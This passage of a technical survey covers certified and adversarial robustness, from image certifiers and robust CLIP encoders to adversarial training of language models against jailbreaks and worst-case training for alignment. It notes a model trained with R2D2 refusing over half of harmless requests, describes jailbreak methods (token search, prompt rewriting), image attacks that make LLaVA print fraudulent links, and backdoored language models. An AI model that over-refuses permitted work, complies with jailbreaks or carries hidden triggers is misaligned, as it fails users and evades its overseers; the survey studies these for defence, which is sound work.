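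Murray also tested whether rounding produces false certificates in practice. For three ordinary networks, an attack searched within the certified radius of every certified test picture for another 8-bit picture that the 32-bit program classified differently, and found none. Murray then added one million to the output of every unit in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the next layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but it makes the rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic about a million times larger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test digits. The attack found counterexamples for 24 of those. It refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%, for a CIFAR-10 network altered in the same way.

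Rounding is therefore unlikely to have inflated the certified accuracies of ordinary networks by much, although Murray's networks are simpler than the CNN7s behind most published results. The risk is greater when the network comes from someone with a reason to cheat, who can also exploit ordinary programming errors. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a bug in how an earlier certifier calculated Lipschitz constants. The bug let anyone who could choose a network's starting weights obtain certificates for pictures on which the network was not robust, even after robust training.

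Murray's method also leaves some numerical gaps. It covers only certain kinds of layer and assumes standard rounding rules that some specialised hardware does not follow.

### Certified wrong answers

A network that gives every picture the same class is robust everywhere but usually wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) use a similar example in *Position* to argue that a certificate on a new input does not show whether the answer is right or whether someone has tampered with the input.

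A verifier can certify a wrong answer. Suppose inputs are single numbers, and a network answers A below 0.5 and B above it. An attacker moves an input of class A from 0.45 to 0.65. The network answers B everywhere between 0.55 and 0.75, so the verifier certifies B at radius 0.1. Cullen and colleagues therefore describe a certificate as a bound on the distance to the nearest change of class. For an attacked input, that change may be back to the right answer. They worry that users who trust the word "certified" will neglect other protections. They also note that certificates can help attackers who have access to them by showing them where not to search.

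Published certified accuracies still hold, because they count a test picture only if the network also labels it correctly. Cullen and colleagues accept that the usual interpretation holds when the true class is known, as it is in many academic papers. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove that accuracy under any attack is at least the certified accuracy if attackers change each picture by at most ε and no such change alters its true class.

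This theorem concerns the whole distribution of pictures, and a test set is only a sample from it. For 10,000 randomly chosen test pictures, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the measured certified accuracy within about 1.4 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence. That holds only if the network's designers did not use those pictures to choose its settings, and if the pictures it is used on come from the same distribution.

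A certificate on a new input can still rule out that a change of at most ε altered the network's answer. Mangal and colleagues point out that if an attacker moved the input by at most ε, the original lies within ε of the input that the network received. A certificate of radius ε around the received input therefore covers the original, and the network gives both the same class. In the example, the attacker moved the input by 0.2, twice the certified radius. A move of 0.1, to 0.55, would also have changed the answer to B, but no sound verifier would have certified that input, because the ball around it includes the original at 0.45, which the network classifies differently. Even when the certificate covers the original, the network may have been wrong about both inputs.

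A system can use this guarantee by rejecting every input that the verifier cannot certify, but the check then has to be fast. Melis and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 seconds per picture, which is impractical for most live systems, while Murray's check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds.

Attackers could also try to force rejections. In the example, the verifier certifies a clean input of 0.35 at radius 0.1. An attacker can move it to 0.45, where the ball crosses the boundary at 0.5 and the system rejects the input. Preventing this requires the network to be robust within 2ε of the clean input. Certified accuracy at radius ε therefore does not measure how often such a system would still answer under attack.

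### Changes outside the ball

Many harmless-looking changes lie outside the balls that certificates usually cover. Moving a handwritten digit one pixel to the side turns some background pixels into ink, which changes their values by almost the full range, far more than the usual radius of 0.3. Cullen and colleagues note that ordinary certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. A sticker on an object also changes some pixels a lot. Mangal and colleagues list several real attacks of this type, including patterned glasses that fool face recognition and patches that make a network mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign.

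A certificate for one norm also gives only a weak guarantee for another. An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 covers ℓ2 changes only up to a length of 8/255, or about 0.031, because an attacker could concentrate the whole change in one pixel value. The usual ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, about 16 times as large.

A network may still handle a change that its certificate doesn't cover. Cullen and colleagues do not measure how certified networks handle rotations or shifts. The evidence on adversarially trained networks is mixed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, note that an MNIST network trained against PGD at radius 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4. They also cite studies in which training against one type of perturbation made networks less robust to others. Mangal and colleagues cite studies in which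 robustness within a norm ball improved robustness to other changes.

Some attacks designed for another norm can be adjusted to fit inside an ℓ∞ ball. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) studied attacks that limit the total change to the pixel values and often make large changes to a few of them. In six of twelve tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the attacks kept at least 95% of their success when no value could change by more than 8/255. These tests used ordinary networks, and results for adversarially trained ones varied more. A certificate for the usual ℓ∞ ball would rule out all perturbations within that limit, so an attacker would have to change at least one value by more than 8/255.

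A verifier can also handle some other changes directly. Mangal and colleagues describe work that represents a rotation by its angle and bounds the network's outputs over a range of angles. This gives a separate certificate for rotations, which does not cover stickers or shifts.

### When the true class changes inside the ball

The theorem of Mangal and colleagues assumes that no perturbation within the ball changes the input's true class. Tramèr and colleagues showed that this is false for many MNIST digits at the radii researchers use. They call the resulting error excessive invariance, because the network keeps its answer when the true class has changed.

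For each of 100 random test digits, their program searched the training set for a digit of another class that closely matched it after small rotations and shifts. It then altered the test digit to resemble that one, within the allowed radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then classified a mixture of altered and original digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new class. They all gave the same answer on 98 of the 100 originals, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

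Tramèr and colleagues also tested a certified network from 2019 with a proven accuracy of at least 87% at radius 0.4:

| Alteration | Digits that changed class for people | Certified network's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Radius 0.3, by program | 21% | not reported |
| Radius 0.3, by hand | 26% | not reported |
| Radius 0.4, by program | 37% | 63% |
| Radius 0.4, by hand | 88% | 12% |

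The network gave the original label to 96% of the digits that a program had altered at radius 0.4. The proof that its answer would stay the same was correct, but that answer was now wrong for many of these digits.

The same problem affects certified accuracy at the standard radius of 0.3. If about 21% of test digits have a point in the ball that people would assign to another class, no network can classify the whole ball correctly for more than about 79% of them. The best networks have a certified accuracy of about 94% at this radius, so for at least 15% of test digits, the certified ball contains a picture that people would read as a different digit. This estimate rests on only 100 digits and could be off by several points. It could also be too low, because the program may have missed other ways to change the class.

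Robust training made this kind of error more common. When perturbations of radius 0.3 changed the class people saw in a digit, an ordinary network assigned the new class 33% of the time, while one trained against PGD at the same radius never did. The comparison used only about 20 digits, but performance also worsened steadily as the training radius increased.

Ordinary testing does not reveal the problem because MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, so digits like the altered ones rarely occur. A network can therefore rely on features that work only for this dataset. For example, having many bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and is hard for an attacker to change, but it does not make a digit an 8. Adding small rotations and shifts during training made networks agree with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

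Choosing a better radius cannot fully solve this. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch in which a pineapple replaces the bird. Random noise of the same ℓ2 length is imperceptible, so a ball large enough to include the noise also includes the pineapple. A perfect distance measure would always place pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes. One could then classify any picture by finding the nearest labelled example, so designing the measure is as hard as classification.

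The problem is probably much smaller on CIFAR-10 at the usual radii. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people, but the larger of the two standard radii is 8/255, about a third of that. At that radius, Bartoldson and colleagues judged about 7% of attacked pictures invalid, though their attack was designed to fool a network rather than people.

### Is the ball a useful test?

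A more basic objection is that real attackers seldom need to make their changes imperceptible. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues questioned the standard threat model. As Mangal and colleagues summarise the objection, this threat model makes attackers too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It limits them to small changes, although real attackers face no such limit, and it lets them set every pixel value separately, which requires complete control over the input. Someone who wears patterned glasses to fool a camera doesn't have that control and doesn't need the picture to look unaltered.

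Mangal and colleagues defend robustness within a norm ball as a minimal requirement. They argue that if a network changes its answer when people see no difference, it relies on features unrelated to the object, whether or not anyone exploits them. They also doubt that anyone could formally specify when two pictures look alike in general. A norm ball is a crude substitute, but it is precise enough to make a proof possible. A second network could judge similarity instead, but an attacker might then fool both networks at once.

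This is a good reason to treat failure inside a small ball as a defect, but it doesn't show that a network that succeeds there is safe against adversarial glasses or stickers. It also applies only if the true class stays the same throughout the ball. This probably holds for nearly all CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 2/255, but it fails for too many MNIST images at 0.3, where certified accuracy above about 79% rewards networks for ignoring visible changes that matter.

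## Do the methods carry over to large vision and language models?

Researchers have adapted adversarial training to vision-language models and large language models, and it helps against many of the attacks they tried. They have hardly extended relaxation-based proofs to models of that size.

### Robust image encoders

CLIP is a model trained on 400 million pictures with captions. It has one encoder for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's embedding with those of sentences such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the sentence whose embedding points in the most similar direction. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no training on those classes. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which answer questions about pictures, pass the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language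 model. Making that encoder robust could therefore protect every model that uses it.

TeCoA (2023) treats CLIP as an ImageNet classifier and applies ordinary adversarial training to its image encoder. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh et al., 2024) points out two problems with this method. TeCoA trains only on sentences for ImageNet's classes, so it can distort the embeddings of everything else. Its loss also doesn't depend on an embedding's length. The embeddings (3, 4) and (6, 8) give the same loss because they point in the same direction, but they are different inputs to a language model that uses the embeddings directly.

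Their own method, FARE, minimises

max over z in the ball around x of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

where φ₀ is the original encoder and φ is the one in training. The embedding of a perturbed picture should match what the original encoder gave for the clean picture, so a change from (3, 4) to (6, 8) now costs 25. FARE needs no labels. If the loss is small, the new encoder also agrees with the old one on clean pictures, and a developer can swap it into LLaVA without retraining the language model. With ten PGD steps and two passes through ImageNet, the training took about 0.2% of the computation that CLIP itself had needed.

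The next table gives average accuracy on 13 zero-shot datasets and LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures:

| Encoder and training radius | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, 2/255 | Zero-shot, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% | 66.9% | 33.8% | 21.8% |
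| FARE, 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% | 63.2% | 41.0% | 31.7% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |

FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is higher clean accuracy. Its small lead in zero-shot accuracy at 4/255 comes from one medical dataset with two classes, where the encoder scores 50%, no better than guessing. Without that dataset, the two methods tie at about 31%. Clean accuracy also falls much more on some datasets than on average. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, FARE at 4/255 lowered it from 62.6% to 18.3%.

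Schlarmann and colleagues also tested attacks that make LLaVA produce an exact sentence of the attacker's choice, such as a link to a fraudulent website. With the original encoder, these attacks succeeded on all 150 combinations of picture and sentence at 2/255. With either encoder trained at 4/255, none succeeded, even at 4/255 with 10,000 attack steps. The robust encoders helped less against pictures designed to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. At 16/255, these pictures raised successful requests from 12 to 24 out of 40 with the original encoder, and from 13 to 15 with FARE. FARE removed most of the pictures' effect, but LLaVA still complied with about a third of the requests because the language model had not changed. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

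Newer methods mostly vary what the encoder learns to match. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses text to guide the training, and *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) replaces short class names with richer descriptions. Other methods leave the encoder unchanged. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) divides these into methods that adjust the prompts and defences that run only when the model is in use. A robust encoder is not more reliable in general, though. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested versions of CLIP on classification, segmentation and question answering with naturally difficult pictures, and the robust versions did worse than the original in most cases.

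### Perturbing words without a ball

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A pixel value can change by as little as 1/255, but a token can only be swapped for another token, and replacing a single word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Text therefore has no natural ball of harmless changes. The aim also differs, since a classifier should keep its answer when a picture changes slightly, whereas a chat model should refuse harmful requests however the user phrases them. Researchers call prompts that get around these refusals jailbreaks.

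A trainer can still search for such prompts and train on them. A method called R2D2 does this by adding tokens to each request, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 of them. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that R2D2 needs 2,570 forward and backward passes per attacked prompt, while their own method needs 20.

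Their method perturbs the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. The first layer turns each token into a vector, and the attack adds a small change to each one, with ten gradient steps and an ℓ2 limit. For models with 7 billion parameters, that limit was 5% to 7.5% of a token vector's average length. The attack makes a particular harmful reply more likely, and the trainer then lowers

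−log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful reply | x + δ) − log p(good reply | ordinary prompt)

Here x + δ is the perturbed prompt, and the last term stops the model from learning to refuse everything. Xhonneux and colleagues call this method CAT. A variant, CAPO, needs no ordinary prompts. It measures how much more the model favours the refusal over the harmful reply than the original model does, and trains that difference towards a fixed value instead of increasing it without limit.

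This training is not guaranteed to help against real prompts. The ball around a token's vector may not contain any other token's vector, and perturbing the existing tokens does not cover attacks that add new ones. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore tested the models with two attacks that use actual text. GCG searches for tokens to add, and PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request. MMLU tests knowledge, and MT-Bench grades conversation out of 10.

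| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered | Token search succeeds | Rewriting succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 54.3% | 6.74 | 100% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Mistral-7B with CAT | 50.7% | 5.81 | 100% | 17.5% | 77.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 69.4% | 8.14 | 97.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Phi-3-mini with CAT | 67.3% | 7.39 | 65% | 5.0% | 40.0% |
| Phi-3-mini with CAPO | 67.2% | 7.53 | 90% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
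| Zephyr-7B with R2D2 | 61.7% | 5.74 | 42.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% |

Robustness to perturbed vectors carried over to the token search. Fine-tuning without attacks changed the token search's success rate by only 2.5 points, so the perturbations must account for most of the gain. CAT did little to protect Mistral against rewriting and nothing to protect Phi-3-mini. The tests used only 40 harmful requests, so an attack that never succeeded could still have a true success rate of up to about 7%. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between robustness to perturbed vectors and to the token search, but their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a sample of only four models.

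Usefulness fell in ways that standard tests can miss. The R2D2 model refused more than half of the harmless requests, including "Tell me a story", because its harmful training examples were phrased as commands and it had learned to refuse commands. Evaluators usually run MMLU without chat formatting, which hid the problem. With that formatting, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 questions, while the original Zephyr refused none.

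### Perturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations that one layer passes to the next, deeper in the network. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) expected this to work better because later layers represent text more abstractly, so one perturbation there might correspond to many different prompts. They perturbed four layers at once, choosing the changes that made a harmful reply most likely.

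On Llama3-8B, they combined this with perturbed token vectors. The success rate of the token search fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, and that of rewriting fell from 8.9% to 3.3%. Refusal training without perturbations had already lowered the rate for the token search to 3.9%, but it raised the rate for rewriting to 14.3%. The combined method lowered the MMLU score by 2.5 points and took nine times as much computation as refusal training. A language model judged which attacks had succeeded, and Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the successes it counted were false. Their figures may therefore overstate how often these attacks succeed, though they also found new jailbreaks by hand.

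### Why new phrasings still work

Adversarially trained language models often still fail when someone rewords or translates a request. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, attribute this to the small number of training prompts. The attack used in training finds failures close to each prompt, but most ways of making the same request are not close to any training prompt. They therefore used a second model to work backwards from harmful replies to prompts that might produce them, and ran CAT on the resulting 1,600 varied prompts.

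Hu and colleagues report substantially higher robustness than with earlier methods. Their approach resembles using generated images on CIFAR-10, and their explanation draws on the same finding by Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning needs more data. They also prove that if the generator imitates real prompts well, the average worst-case loss is similar on generated and real prompts, but nobody can check this condition for all the ways people write.

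*MixAT* (2025) combines perturbed vectors with attacks on actual text, because training on either alone generalised poorly in its experiments. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) introduces WARDEN, which gives more weight to the examples on which the model does worst. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation needed for latent adversarial training, but so far only for language models used as classifiers.

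All these gains are less certain than those for image classifiers, because there is no agreed equivalent of AutoAttack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) says that many evaluations reuse fixed lists of jailbreaks that worked on older models, and that this is worse than how image classifiers were tested a decade ago. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that adversarial training can overfit the attacks it uses, and finds that attacks designed for a specific defence keep revealing weaknesses. Successful attacks are also difficult to count. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that language models are unreliable judges of whether an attack has worked.

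### Proofs for text and transformers

Certification needs a defined set of allowed changes, and for text this is usually a list of substitutes for each word. A ten-word sentence with five substitutes for each word has 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, versions. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) covers them all at once by putting an interval around the vectors of each word and its substitutes, then applying IBP. As with images, training on these bounds makes them much tighter. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) does the same for changed characters.

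Interval bound propagation (IBP) works for shallow networks. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), IBP gave no usable result for BERT, an early transformer language model, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth. The paper's method, which does not use intervals, certified 76.45% of IMDB film reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews against word substitutions.

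Transformers are also hard to bound because of attention, which passes information between tokens. For each token, attention multiplies the token's query vector by every token's key vector to get scores. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors.

A verifier that bounds these steps separately loses information at each one. Suppose a query and a key both equal a number t between −1 and 1. Their product is t², which lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic gives −1 to 1. Now suppose two tokens have scores between −1 and 1, and both have the value 1. The output is always 1 because the weights sum to 1. But each weight alone can be anything from 0.12 to 0.88, so separate bounds allow outputs from 0.24 to 1.76. The verifier then carries these wider ranges into the next layer.

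Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, remove the second kind of loss with the tightest bound possible from the score ranges alone. They tested it on small attention models for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. The first kind is harder to avoid. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that finding the exact worst case for a single attention unit, or head, is NP-hard when the query can vary, even with two tokens. The problem is easy if the query is fixed. Ataei also shows that bounding one operation at a time is loose because it adds up the operations' separate worst cases, which may not occur together. For example, if two operations contribute t² and −t², with t between −1 and 1, the total is always 0, but their separate maxima add up to 1.

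Ataei's relaxation treats an attention head's scores and values jointly. On every head of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, its bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. But the method bounds each head separately, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads in 12 successive blocks, so the results do not certify the whole model.

VGG16 was the largest network for which relaxation bounds produced proofs in the 2026 verification competition. The verifier α,β-CROWN left many problems undecided even on the competition's vision transformers, which are far smaller. The 7-billion-parameter models in the adversarial training experiments are about 50 times as large as VGG16, and their attention layers make the bounds harder to compute.

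### Worst-case training in AI alignment

Some proposals for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their designers intend, also rely on training against the worst case. In a 2018 essay on optimising worst-case performance, Paul Christiano argued that good average behaviour is not enough for a powerful system, since a single failure could quickly do irreversible damage. He considered the difficulty of preventing such failures one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with current methods might be impossible. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) proposed the familiar remedy of finding inputs on which the model fails and training on them.

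Sometimes an adversary knows what kind of input would make a model fail but cannot produce one. The personal notes *low vs high stakes alignment* give the example of a model that behaves harmfully only when given a solution to a hard logic puzzle, like the 3-SAT problems used to test verifiers. An adversary that can't solve the puzzle can't trigger the failure, but it can still describe the trigger.

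Evan Hubinger built on this idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). The adversary only has to describe a kind of situation, called a pseudo-input, in which the model would behave unacceptably. The trainer penalises the model according to how likely the situation is and how likely the model is to misbehave in it. Estimating the likelihood of misbehaviour without running the model on a real input requires understanding how the model works internally, so the proposal depends on progress in interpreting networks.

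"Relaxed" here means that the adversary's task is easier, not that the method uses a convex relaxation. Both kinds of relaxation can penalise a model for something that no real input would cause. But a convex relaxation is guaranteed to cover every case, while the adversary's descriptions may miss the dangerous one.

The image results give some reason for caution about these proposals. After years of work, the best CIFAR-10 classifiers still fail on about a quarter of test pictures at 8/255, even though the allowed changes and correct answers are exactly defined. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) calls progress on robustness modest despite the attention it has received, and argues that this matters because most alignment schemes rely on helper models that must be robust too. Catastrophic overfitting is another reason for caution, because a model could similarly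 learn to pass an adversary's tests without becoming safe.

Accuracy in small perturbation balls is a poor guide to whether adversarial or certified training can prevent catastrophes. A classifier has to pick the one right class at every point in the ball, while a language model may have many acceptable responses, such as refusing or asking for help, which could make the alignment problem easier. It could also be harder, because the dangerous inputs may be nothing like the training data, and nobody has a formula for "unacceptable" that a verifier could check.

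Latent adversarial training is a closer test, because a perturbed activation can represent an input that nobody has found. Sheshadri and colleagues tried it on backdoors, which make a language model misbehave when a hidden trigger appears. They cite earlier work in which ordinary adversarial training made one such backdoor stronger. Their method removed backdoors more effectively than standard fine-tuning, even though they trained without the triggers and with only a vague description of the bad behaviour. The evaluators knew the triggers, so they could check afterwards that the backdoor was gone. With a failure that nobody planted, an evaluator would first have to find an input that causes it, which is the problem relaxed adversarial training was meant to avoid.
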